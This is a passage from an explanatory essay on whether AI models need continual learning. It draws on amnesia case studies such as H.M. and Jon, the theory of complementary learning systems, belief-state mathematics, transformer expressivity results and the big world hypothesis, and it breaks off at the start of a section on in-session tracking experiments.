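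The essay ends with a scenario set in late 2027. An AI works alongside a user for a week, and the user gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the AI learned, by self-distillation, dreaming or some method not yet known. Each version can do slightly different work from the last, and the model's skills gradually extend beyond what its original training covered. Late 2027 is well before 2032, but a system that updates once a week with a user's approval could exist years before one that learns as quickly as a person.

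### Pooling what many copies learn

Unlike human colleagues, copies of one model could, in principle, merge what they had learned. Patel argued in 2025 that an AI with copies in every occupation would in effect be learning every job in the world, and might become superintelligent in practice without any further improvement in its algorithms. Greenblatt added that this might not happen so quickly if efficient learning took a great deal of computation.

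Patel was more restrained in his December essay. He discussed a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents might do jobs and send their experience back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. Patel expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. By the millionth, there might be few important situations that other copies had not already seen. He also doubted that the first company to make progress would get far ahead, because its rivals could use the product, see roughly how it worked and copy it.

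When Patel raised the subject in their interview, Sutskever predicted very rapid economic growth but would not say how rapid. He expected companies to specialise. If one spent heavily on mastering litigation, for example, others would not find it worthwhile to repeat the effort. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could place a copy in every occupation, and Sutskever called this a valid argument.

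Pooling the experience of many copies is a better reason to change a model's weights than any single job is. Six months of one accountant's experience might fit in a context window, but the experience of a million accountants would not. Copies could still share some of it through files, such as a list of common errors, but a general improvement in judgement would be hard to pass on that way. Pooling is also useful only for what the copies' jobs have in common. One laboratory's way of preparing slides is of little use to another, and many clients would object if what their accountant had learned reached a competitor. Patel's original argument for continual learning rests on this local knowledge, so its premises apply least to the work where pooling should help most.

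### What would test the argument

Several of these premises are empirical, but their proponents have mostly argued from anecdote and analogy. The table lists observations that would count as evidence for or against each.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Models do not improve with practice at a job as people do | Give a model and new employees the same work and feedback for six months, and compare how much each improves, ignoring where they started |
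| Notes cannot carry tacit skill | Run one model on later tasks with no record, with its own notes, with the full record and with updated weights |
| Lack of learning keeps models out of whole jobs | Have an expert supply all the relevant background by hand, and count the failures that remain |
| Training on repeatable tasks will not transfer to unrepeatable ones | Increase such training, and measure success on long projects that the model gets to attempt only once |
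| Models generalise worse than people | Teach both one skill from the same few examples, and test them on a related skill |
| Automated research will close the gap early | See whether systems that cannot retain their experience discover better ways of learning |
| General AI is a mind that can learn every job | No test, because this is a definition |

Comparing how well a model does with notes, full records and updated weights would best distinguish the positions. If it did as well with its notes as with updated weights, Lambert would be right about that job. If the full record helped and notes did not, the problem would be what the notes left out, and longer contexts might solve it. Only if updated weights did better than the full record would the result support the claim that the learning has to be stored in the weights. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison as models and harnesses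 improved.

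## Case studies of people who cannot form new memories

Patel and Sutskever both use the human learner as their standard. A few people have lost part of their ability to learn through surgery or brain injury, and researchers have recorded in detail what they could still do. The best known is Henry Molaison, an American who was known in the scientific literature as H.M. during his lifetime.

### H.M. after his operation

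H.M. wound motors until epilepsy left him unable to work. In September 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville tried to reduce his seizures by removing tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, as far as 8 cm back from their tips. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, thought this had probably destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, along with the neighbouring amygdala. Brain scans in the 1990s showed that he had lost less. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, roughly the rear half of the hippocampus was still partly intact, although nobody ever determined whether it worked.

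The seizures became less severe, but H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. Half an hour after lunch he could not remember having eaten. Ten months after his family moved house he still did not know the new address. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting faster. Neurologists call this inability to form new memories anterograde amnesia. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation, but older ones seemed intact.

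His intelligence did not decline after the operation. His IQ (100 is average) was 104 shortly before it and 112 in 1955. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that it had risen to 118 by 1962, probably because he was having fewer seizures. But his memory quotient, scored on a similar scale, was 67 in 1955 and 64 in 1962.

A card-sorting test shows how well H.M. could adapt in the moment. The subject sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and has to work out the current rule from the examiner's responses. After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. In 1962 H.M. got through all six stages in 84 cards, and he made unusually few of the common errors in which people stick to a rule that has stopped working. At the end he believed he had used the same rule throughout. Milner and colleagues suspected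 that his amnesia helped, because he quickly forgot the old rule.

### What he could still learn

In 1962 Brenda Milner reported that H.M. could acquire a new motor skill. She had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which reverses the movements. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember doing the task before. He still had the skill when tested nearly a year later.

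The result became a standard example of skill without knowledge, but *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M. received spoken instructions at every session and used them, even though he later forgot doing so. His movements showed lasting improvement, but someone had to tell him what to do each time. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues also tested 28 amnesic patients on a task that involves following a moving target by hand, and all 28 learned it normally.

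Facts were much harder to learn. Researchers tried to teach H.M. eight rare words, such as "quotidian", and stopped after 20 trials because he had not learned any. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) reports that healthy people needed 7.3 trials on average, and that the researchers estimated H.M. would have needed 335. He did learn a few facts, however. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for eight years, all of them after the operation. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy on a coin and knew that he had been assassinated, but could not name his successor. He had been exposed to both the layout of the house and the news of Kennedy's death thousands of times.

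### Children who learned without remembering events

H.M. had 27 years of ordinary learning before his memory loss, so his case cannot show whether a mind can develop without normal memory. Children with early brain injuries provide a closer test. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) describes three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. One was injured at birth, one by age 4 and one at age 9. Episodic memory is memory for particular events, and semantic memory is knowledge of facts and word meanings. All three had very poor episodic memory, but they attended ordinary schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

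*Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes Jon, who has developmental amnesia from a brain injury soon after birth. On one visit to the researchers' laboratory, he had to climb 171 steps at the underground station because the lift was out of order. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He remembered that he usually took the lift, but not that he had climbed the stairs that morning. In a group of 18 patients with the same condition, the average IQ was 95. Their average memory quotient was 61, compared with 108 in a matched comparison group.

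These patients learn slowly but forget little. In one study, healthy people needed three rounds of teaching to recall a set of new facts reliably, while Jon could recall only half of them after six. Twelve weeks later, Jon remembered 17% of the facts from the first session, and the healthy people remembered only 20% because they had forgotten so much.

*Slowly learned but not forgotten* (Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin, 2025) describes CJ, a boy who lost most of his episodic memory after brain tumours at the age of 11. At 15 he learned twelve abbreviations over three weekly sessions, with far more repetition than his younger sister needed. Five years later he recalled nine of them and she recalled three. But he seldom knew where he had learned them, and attributed "IMF" to a television quiz. The study compared only these two people, and CJ may have come across some of the abbreviations again in the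 meantime.

Duff and colleagues dispute the common conclusion that people can learn facts normally without the hippocampus. They argue that after H.M. failed to learn a single word, researchers lowered their standard of proof and began to treat any learning above zero as evidence that facts do not depend on the hippocampus. They point out that the patients injured as children also learn more slowly and acquire less than healthy people in laboratory tests. These patients had not lost the whole hippocampus. In the three original cases it was still 43% to 61% of normal size, although such shrinkage may mean that nearly all its neurons are gone.

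The age at injury also matters, though it is unclear how much. A woman known as P.S., injured at 40, kept her old vocabulary but had trouble with words and famous names that appeared afterwards. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself in ways that an adult brain cannot. If the brain loses this ability, it seems to do so after childhood. In *Developmental amnesia*, Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues compared six children injured before their first birthday with five injured between 6 and 14, and by Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin's account the two groups had much the same pattern of memory.

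### A fast store and a slow store

The most influential explanation of these patterns, the theory of complementary learning systems, came partly from artificial neural networks. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published it in 1995. They started from a problem in such networks called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a small network that knows about various birds and fish has to learn that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. It learns this quickly if it trains only on the penguin, but that damages what it knew about the other animals. Mixing the penguin in with the old examples slows the learning but preserves the earlier knowledge.

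A learner therefore faces a conflict. It needs to record a single event at once, but it can extract general patterns safely only by making small changes over many examples. The theory holds that the brain divides the work:

1. The hippocampus stores each new episode quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little, so that one memory does not overwrite another.
2. It later replays these episodes, particularly during rest and sleep, mixed with older ones.
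3. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, changes its connections slightly with each replay and gradually acquires the regularities.

Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory in 2016. They proposed that replay can favour the experiences that matter most to the learner's goals, and accepted that the neocortex can learn fast when new information fits what it already knows. Engineers have since adopted replay to train artificial networks.

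The theory explains H.M. fairly well. He lost the fast store and kept what had already reached the slow one. The gap in his memory before the operation would then consist of experiences that had not yet been transferred. Jon and the other children are harder to explain, because they should have struggled to learn to speak if the neocortex learned only from what the hippocampus replayed. Elward and Vargha-Khadem conclude that the children's neocortex learns directly from experience, slowly and with many repetitions. Everyday life would provide those repetitions for common words, which a child hears thousands of times, but not for events that happen only once.

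### How far a frozen model resembles these patients

An article in Transformer compares Claude to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The article says today's models have an equivalent of the neocortex but not of the hippocampus. That description fits a model that carries no notes between sessions. Within a session, though, the context window partly fills the role of the hippocampus, since it holds each new event immediately without changing the weights.

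| | During the current task | Events of last week | Slow learning from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | A few items, until something distracted him | Almost nothing | Motor skills, the layout of his home, a few facts |
| Jon and similar patients | Normal working memory, poor recall of events | Very little | Language and general knowledge |
| Frozen model without notes | Whatever is in the context window | Nothing | None |
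| Frozen model with notes | Whatever is in the context window | Whatever the harness saved and can find | None in the weights |

H.M. and patients like him could remember a three-digit number for several minutes, but forgot it as soon as their attention shifted. A model can return to an instruction from hundreds of pages earlier in the same session, and it can use the definition of a rare word after reading it once. But H.M.'s brain kept changing with experience, retaining the mirror-drawing skill and the floor plan, while a frozen model's weights stay the same however many sessions it runs.

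Amnesic patients may also gradually lose old knowledge, whereas a model with frozen weights keeps what it learned, even as that knowledge goes out of date. Duff and colleagues cite a study in which amnesic patients listed about half as many features as other people did for common words such as "shirt", including words they had known long before their injury. If the hippocampus helps to maintain old knowledge, the patients may lose more of these details over the years.

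None of these patients matches the last row of the table. A match would be someone who remembered every event of the past year but whose general knowledge and skills had stopped developing. This case matters most for the claim that weights must change after release, because people who think notes are enough are proposing a system of this kind. H.M. had instead lost the fast store, which files can partly replace.

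### Herd's argument from employment

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, uses people with dense amnesia to predict what AI companies will build. He writes that such people are not very employable for knowledge work. Like Patel, he thinks written instructions are a poor substitute for what a normal worker learns on the job, though they would do for simple office tasks. Even someone doing data entry learns which two fields people tend to mix up, and Herd expects that writing down every such point would be as maddening as it reportedly is with AI agents. He adds that people use their memory of events to keep track of large projects, and that a system without memory has to work out the same solution again each time, which costs money. He concludes that agents that can learn in use should have a large economic advantage, and that companies will add memory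 to them. His main concern is that this memory could also change how a system applies its goals.

The case reports mostly suggest that severe memory loss limits work and independence, even in people with normal or high IQs. After his father's death, H.M. had a sheltered job at a state rehabilitation centre, typically mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard for display. After six months he could not describe the job or the place. H.M.'s surgeon, Scoville, had also operated on a doctor, D.C., for schizophrenia. D.C. still had an IQ of 122, but after six weeks in one hospital he believed he had arrived the night before. Jon has a verbal IQ of 108 and stayed at an ordinary school until he was 18. According to *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, his memory makes it difficult for him to work, and at 28 he was a gardener's assistant. *Using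 recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* (Elward, Limond and colleagues, 2024) reports that young people with the condition do not become as independent as others their age and rely heavily on relatives and teachers.

Jon's case is the most informative because he does learn from experience. He keeps up with the news, and his general knowledge was slightly better than that of a group of university students, but slowly learning facts did not make up for losing track of events. For AI, this suggests that a company could retrain its model regularly and still have an agent that has no record of what it promised a client on Tuesday. A file could hold that record, and Herd's definition of memory allows for files. It covers any learning during use that outlasts a session, including summaries and searchable records as well as further training, so his argument supports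 only the need for lasting state.

The argument is weaker when it moves from employing people to employing machines. An amnesic employee draws a full salary and needs a supervisor, while a model is cheap to run. The model's harness also retrieves its notes, whereas H.M. would have had to remember that he had any. A firm might well use such a system for work it would never give to H.M. Herd calls the comparison an intuition pump, and recalls that two patients made up most of the clinical literature when he studied it.

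### What a handful of cases can establish

H.M.'s card sorting is enough to refute the idea that flexible reasoning in the moment requires the ability to form lasting memories of events, and the children's schooling is enough to refute the idea that language and general knowledge require normal memory for events. But all of these people had some lasting state. H.M. had everything he had learned by the age of 27, and the children kept adding to what they knew. A person who had retained nothing since birth would not know a single word, so no patient could show that general intelligence is possible without any lasting state. A frozen model also has lasting state, which it acquired in training as H.M. acquired his in his first 27 years.

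A few failures are not enough to show that lasting memory is necessary, and the patients also had other problems that affect work. H.M. still had seizures, and his epilepsy drugs had probably damaged his cerebellum, which helps to control movement. D.C. had been in hospital for schizophrenia before he lost his memory. Scoville and Milner did compare ten patients. All those with damage to the hippocampus on both sides had some memory loss, and the one whose operation had spared it on both sides had none. This is good evidence about what the hippocampus does in people, but not about what a machine with a different design would need.

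Like neural networks, brains store what they learn in their connections, so human cases rarely show whether a task requires memory inside the network or just memory of some kind. A more direct test would give an amnesic person an assistant who recorded everything at work and handed over the relevant notes before each task. If that person could then do a demanding office job, notes would be enough for that job. A failure would be harder to interpret, since people read slowly and the assistant might choose the wrong notes.

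## Theory: when past events and their order change the right answer

An amnesic person who can't form new memories could work with a tireless assistant who records everything. Mathematics can show whether a machine version of this pair could in principle match a learner that changes internally. The path-dependent reasoner defined earlier updates its state with each input, s′ = g(s, x), then produces an output from the new state and the input, y = h(s′, x). A stateless classifier computes its output from the input alone, y = f(x). Only the reasoner's state s has to change, so the rules g and h can stay fixed.

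### When a tally is enough

Suppose a system keeps a running total that starts at 5 and accepts the messages "double", "add 3" and "report". After "double" and then "add 3", the correct report is 13. After "add 3" and then "double", it is 16. The final message is "report" in both cases, so a stateless classifier gives the same answer both times and gets at least one wrong. A path-dependent reasoner needs only one number, s, as its state. Its rule g doubles s or adds 3 to it, and h returns s when the message is "report".

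A tally of past messages would not help here, because both histories contain one doubling and one addition. A tally would be enough to predict tosses of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. If the coin lands heads with probability p, every sequence of n tosses with k heads has the same probability, p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Someone who initially considers every bias equally likely therefore needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tosses, and should put the chance of heads on the next toss at (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 8/12 after seven heads in ten tosses.

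In office work, the order of past events matters in some cases but not in others. A client's list of allergies is the same in whatever order the client mentions them. But if the client moves a meeting to Tuesday and then to Thursday, the order determines when it takes place.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, call language models "stateless at inference" and describe an agent built from one as a fixed function that software calls repeatedly, including the text record each time. In the notation above, the record is s, the rule g adds each new message to it, and the frozen model supplies h. They also propose measuring how well this arrangement works by the share of recall questions the agent answers correctly. For example, a tester tells the agent at step 1 that its ID is 2934 and asks for the number at step 4.

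### Decisions when part of the situation is hidden

An agent often cannot see everything that matters to its decision. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the world has a hidden state z, which changes over time and may depend on the agent's actions. After each action a, the agent receives an observation o that gives imperfect information about z. The best action can therefore depend on the whole history of observations and actions.

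The agent does not have to keep that history, however. It can keep a belief state b, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state in light of everything so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(z′) ∝ P(o | z′) × Σ_z P(z′ | z, a) b(z)

The sum predicts how the world has changed, and the factor in front of it raises the probability of hidden states that make the observation likely. The formula uses the old belief but none of the earlier observations. Two histories that produce the same belief therefore have the same best action. Mathematicians call the belief a sufficient summary of the history.

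For example, suppose a pump is working today but has a 10% chance of breaking each day, and stays broken once it breaks. Its gauge reads "low" on 90% of days when the pump is broken and on 20% of days when it is working. If the gauge reads "low" tomorrow and "normal" the day after, the chance that the pump is broken is 33% after the first reading and 8% after the second. If the readings come in the opposite order, the final chance is 36%. A manager who waits for both readings, and then sends an engineer if the chance exceeds 20%, should send one only in the second case.

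The calculation assumes that the manager knows how often pumps break. If not, the rate can become part of the hidden state, so that the manager's belief covers both the pump's condition and the rate. In this framework, learning a general fact about pumps and remembering yesterday's reading are the same operation. But an exact belief about 30 yes-or-no facts that may depend on one another requires about a billion probabilities, so practical systems have to approximate.

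### How a fixed function can imitate a changing one

Take any system with a starting state s₀, an update rule g and an output rule h. A function F that never changes can reproduce its behaviour if it receives the full history:

1. The harness gives F all the inputs so far, x₁ to x_t, in order.
2. F starts from s₀ and applies g to each input in turn until it reaches s_t.
3. F returns h(s_t, x_t), which is exactly what the original system would have returned.

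The list of inputs grows, but F stays the same. If the original system uses random numbers, the harness can include them in the list.

F repeats a lot of work. To answer 1,000 inputs one after another, it makes 500,500 updates in total, while the original system makes 1,000. Another fixed function, G(s, x) = (s′, y), avoids this by returning the new state s′ along with its answer y. The harness passes that state back with the next input, so the same function can run indefinitely with a notes file as its memory.

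The argument also covers systems that learn by changing their weights. Let s be the weights θ, and let g be an ordinary training step, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ, x), where L measures the error on example x, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. Given all the examples, F would run the training itself and answer as the trained network would. The system therefore needs state somewhere, but not necessarily in the weights.

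The proof shows only that F exists. A transformer of practical size may not be able to compute it, and training may never find it. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a frozen transformer could not reproduce millions of weight updates within its context, and the proof does not contradict this.

### How much a state can hold

A memory of m bits has 2^m possible settings, so ten bits can distinguish at most 1,024 histories. If more than 2^m histories each require different behaviour later, at least two of them must leave the memory in the same setting, and the system will treat them alike when it should not.

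How much memory a history requires depends on how many distinctions between possible pasts matter for later decisions, not simply on its length. Recording whether a million coin tosses contained an odd or even number of heads takes one bit, but repeating the tosses in order takes a million bits. Likewise, a worker's six months of experience may or may not reduce to a short list of rules.

The same limit applies to a context window. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model that reads text of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. At his example limit of 4,096 tokens, a window with a 50,000-token vocabulary can hold about 64,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. A window of 2 million tokens can hold about 4 megabytes. The key-value cache is far larger,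 but the network computes it from the text, so it cannot distinguish more histories than the text does.

External memory removes the fixed limit. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a store of named values and left its weights unchanged. The system repeats a cycle:

1. The software fetches the next prompt from the store and fills in any values that it mentions.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes a few assignments, such as a new value for one cell and the name of the next prompt.
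3. A simple text-matching program copies the assignments into the store.

Schuurmans used 15 such prompts to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program if it has enough memory. The machine has 15 internal states and reads one symbol at a time, either 0 or 1. In state A, for instance, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves one cell to the right, then switches to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1. There are at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so he could check that the model responded correctly to each one.

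*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the text-matching programs weaken this result, and that a model can achieve the same by generating text without external memory. In either case, a frozen model can serve as the processor of a general computer, which could run any learning algorithm. But a person had to write the prompts that made Flan-U-PaLM behave this way. Universality does not show that a model would find the right program for a new job by itself, or run it efficiently.

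### Why writing out steps helps

A transformer may have all the relevant history in its context window and still be unable to work out what that history implies. It passes the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer text gives each layer more to process but does not add layers, so the number of operations that can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before, stays the same.

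Complexity theory makes this limit precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can count and their size grows polynomially with the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. It then shows what the transformer gains from a chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering.

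| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory |
| About n | Anything a finite automaton can compute, and some harder problems |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

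A finite automaton starts in state q₀ and updates its state with each input by a fixed rule, q_i = δ(q_{i−1}, x_i). This is the rule g from above with a finite number of states. An example is tracking a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps. If TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, then no transformer can track the ball for arbitrarily long inputs without writing out intermediate steps. With one written step per swap, a transformer can write the ball's position each time and use it to find the next position.

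Some tasks that depend on history are easier. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that a single-layer transformer can learn to tell whether a count is odd or even, where order is irrelevant. The doubling-and-adding task can also avoid the limit, although order matters there. Each "add 3" contributes 3 × 2^d to the final total, where d is the number of doublings after it, so a circuit can compute all the contributions in parallel and then add them up. Order dependence alone therefore does not make a problem inherently serial. For problems that are inherently serial, the same paper proves that a transformer that writes out T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

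Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network scales its internal values. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. A later overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), lists a proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in real models, can simulate any Turing machine if they can write an unlimited number of steps. The proven limits on transformers concern inputs that can grow without bound, so a deep model may well handle short sequences without writing out steps. How well real models follow a changing situation has to be tested by experiment.

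The results are evidence that a model needs a working state, but little evidence that it needs continual learning through weight updates. Merrill and Sabharwal say the results apply to transformers "even with ideal parameters", so retraining a model would not remove the limit on immediate answers. A system that updated some weights after every token would carry a state in those weights, but written tokens can also provide one.

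### The big world hypothesis

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed base their case for continual learning on the size of the world. Their big world hypothesis is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (2024, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In an earlier version of the hypothesis, the agent is too small even to represent the best way to behave. Javed presented that version in a talk reported by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta.

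In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton argues that an agent must keep learning. The world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so anything an agent knows about it must be a severe approximation. An agent does best when it fits its approximation to the part of the world it is in, and it has to refit the approximation when it moves to another part.

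The idea that an agent is too small for its world is older. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) observes that an agent that is part of its environment cannot hold an exact model of it, since the model would have to include the whole agent. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) shows that if a learner's memory grows faster than the number of possible states of the world, its performance approaches that of an ideal learner with unlimited memory. If memory grows no faster than the number of states, a gap remains, and under a further assumption the learner eventually does worse as both grow. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) adds that a small agent has to choose what to keep, because it cannot store all the information the world offers.

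None of this implies that the agent should keep its approximation in its weights. Limited memory makes it unavoidable to forget some things and choose what to keep, but a harness also makes such choices when it decides which notes to put in the context window. When the interviewer suggested that common skills could sit in the weights and personal details in the context, Javed agreed that context can be part of the state but said "you still need to be able to update the weights". He gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet. This shows that people can replace a skill that has worked for 20 years but, like the amnesia cases, it does not show where a machine would have to store the new skill.

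The interviewer also pointed out that some self-driving cars learned mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers built the simulators and fixed them whenever the cars met something the simulators had wrong. In his view, the learning continued, but people were doing it. Periodic retraining of language models fits this description too. Sutton and Javed want the agent to do this learning itself. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

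Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to turn the idea into a theorem in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model an agent as a finite region inside a much larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. The agent has an internal state, a rule that updates that state and a rule that produces actions. They prove that such an agent is equivalent to a stateful policy in a partially observable decision process, and that its finite size rules out some patterns of behaviour.

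Their theorem that an agent does worse if it stops learning applies only to a goal they call interactivity. In algorithmic terms, interactivity is

K(future) − K(future | past)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's behaviour. It is high when future behaviour is complex but past behaviour makes it predictable. To make this measurable, they compare the prediction errors of a learner that has stopped learning with those of one that continues. If learning stops, the difference is zero by construction. An agent with this goal must keep learning because the goal rewards learning, which tells us little about an agent whose goal is to file tax returns.

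The theorem gave the researchers a way to test learning algorithms. An agent saw only its own actions and tried to make them easy to predict for a predictor that kept learning but hard to predict for one that had stopped. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind modern AI relies on, could not keep this up, but deep linear networks could, and they did better with more layers. The researchers link the failure to loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn.

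*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, their internal representations of the world converge. If a model learned the rules that generate reality by training on a wide enough range of environments, it could act well in new ones without further learning. Even a model that knew every general rule would not know whether a particular pump was broken or which date format a new client used. It would still need some state to hold such facts, though it might not need new weights.

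### Tracking something that drifts

A frozen estimate can become less accurate as the world changes. Suppose the best setting for a machine moves each day by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance 0.01. A model's estimate of the setting is exactly right on the day its weights are frozen. The variances of independent changes add up, so after 100 days the estimate's expected squared error is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0.

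Now suppose someone measures the setting each day with an error whose variance is 0.04. A system that uses yesterday's reading has an expected squared error of 0.05, with 0.04 from the measurement and 0.01 from the setting's one move since then. The frozen estimate is better for the first four days, equal on the fifth and worse after that.

A running estimate does better still. Each day it moves 39% of the way from its old value to the new reading, the best fraction for these two variances.

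| Method, after 100 days | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Frozen estimate | 1.0 |
| Plain average of the last 100 readings | 0.34 |
| Yesterday's reading | 0.05 |
| Running estimate | 0.026 |

The plain average does badly because it gives a reading from three months ago as much weight as yesterday's. An average works for the coin because its bias never changes, but when a quantity drifts, the order of the readings matters.

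The example supports the need to keep updating but does not require new weights. In the running estimate, readings more than ten days old have less than 1% of the total influence. A harness could put the last ten readings in the context window, and a frozen model that knew the rule could calculate almost the same answer. The harness could also store the running estimate as a single number in a file.

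The context window would be too small if a good answer depended on too much recent experience to fit in it and no short summary could replace that experience. At four tokens per reading, a window of 2 million tokens could hold ten readings for each of 50,000 settings. A harness that managed a million settings would have to fetch readings for only the relevant ones, which would fail if the answer depended on all the settings together.

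To write a summary, a person or the model must also identify what to track, which in this example is one number. Nobody can name the numbers that make up a video editor's sense of an audience, so notes might omit them. Training on experience adjusts whichever weights reduce the error, without anyone having to name what changed. This is a stronger argument for changing the weights than the argument from the size of the world, but it assumes that notes cannot convey tacit skill, and only experiments can settle whether that is true.

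The frozen model's rule could also become outdated. If the daily variance rose from 0.01 to 0.25, the best running estimate would move 88% of the way to each new reading, and a model that still moved 39% would react too slowly. A better model would adjust the fraction as its errors grew, and the fraction would then become part of its state. A system that learns by changing its weights has a similar problem, because its learning rule may not suit a new situation either. The dispute is then partly about whether the fixed rule that a language model acquires in training and applies to its context handles more kinds of change than a fixed rule that updates weights.

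### A proposal for machines that learn by themselves

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a design for a system that would keep changing its own weights. They write that AI models learn essentially nothing after release because companies have outsourced the learning to human experts, who collect the data, choose the training methods and decide when to use them. They argue, much as Sutton and Javed do, that larger training sets will not solve the problem because real life always contains unfamiliar cases and keeps changing.

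Their starting point is a toddler with a new toy. The child may try things at random, watch another child, follow an adult's instructions, or pause and imagine what the toy could do, and nobody has to schedule these activities. The design divides the job among three components:

- System A learns by observation. It predicts missing or future parts of what it sees and hears, as a language model predicts text.
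- System B learns by action. It tries to maximise its total reward over time, as in reinforcement learning.
- System M controls the other two. It monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and decides what data each receives, when each should learn, and when to replay stored experiences.

A and B would make up for each other's weaknesses. Learning by action usually takes many attempts, and A could reduce that number by predicting the results of actions. Learning by observation depends on the data that happens to arrive, and B could find more useful data. Game-playing programs such as MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it, already combine the two, but engineers fix the procedure in advance.

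Dupoux and colleagues do not expect engineers to design all the starting conditions by hand. They propose two nested loops, modelled on evolution and childhood. In the inner loop, a system "lives" in a simulated environment and learns:

A_{i+1}, B_{i+1} = Update(M, A_i, B_i, Env)

In the outer loop, a search procedure changes the inherited settings, φ, which determine M and the starting versions of A and B, so that later systems do better over a whole life. M does not change during a life. In the terms used earlier, A and B are the state s, and M is part of the fixed rule g. Even this design for open-ended learning therefore has a frozen controller, so the imitation argument applies to it and the case for changing weights has to be practical.

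The design would be very demanding in practice, because a whole simulated life provides only one data point for the outer loop. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of lives, each with millions of data points of its own, which comes to more than a trillion in total. The simulators would have to run faster than real time and still be realistic, though Sutton dismisses any simulation of the world as "microscopic". Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and report no experiment with the complete system. They think that fully autonomous learners with a broad range are "probably decades away".

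They do suggest how to test one. Researchers could count how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure they need to learn a language as well as a child does. Both tests measure sample efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a system could do well on the video game test without changing its weights. The language test is much harder for today's models, which are trained on far more words than any child hears.

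## Experiments on following a changing situation within one session

A transcript or a notes file is useful only if the model can reason correctly from it. Researchers test this with short tasks in which the context window contains everything the model needs. These tasks do not require memory between sessions or finding a fact in a very long input.

Path dependence is wanted when different histories lead to different situations, as when a client moves a meeting to Tuesday and then to Thursday. It is unwanted if the system gives different answers even though two histories lead to the same situation. For example, a customer who asks for six chairs in one message and adds two tables in the next should get the same delivery as someone who asks for everything at once. If a model drafts an order for six chairs after the first message and then leaves out the tables, it has followed its own early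 guess instead of what the customer said.

### Objects that change places

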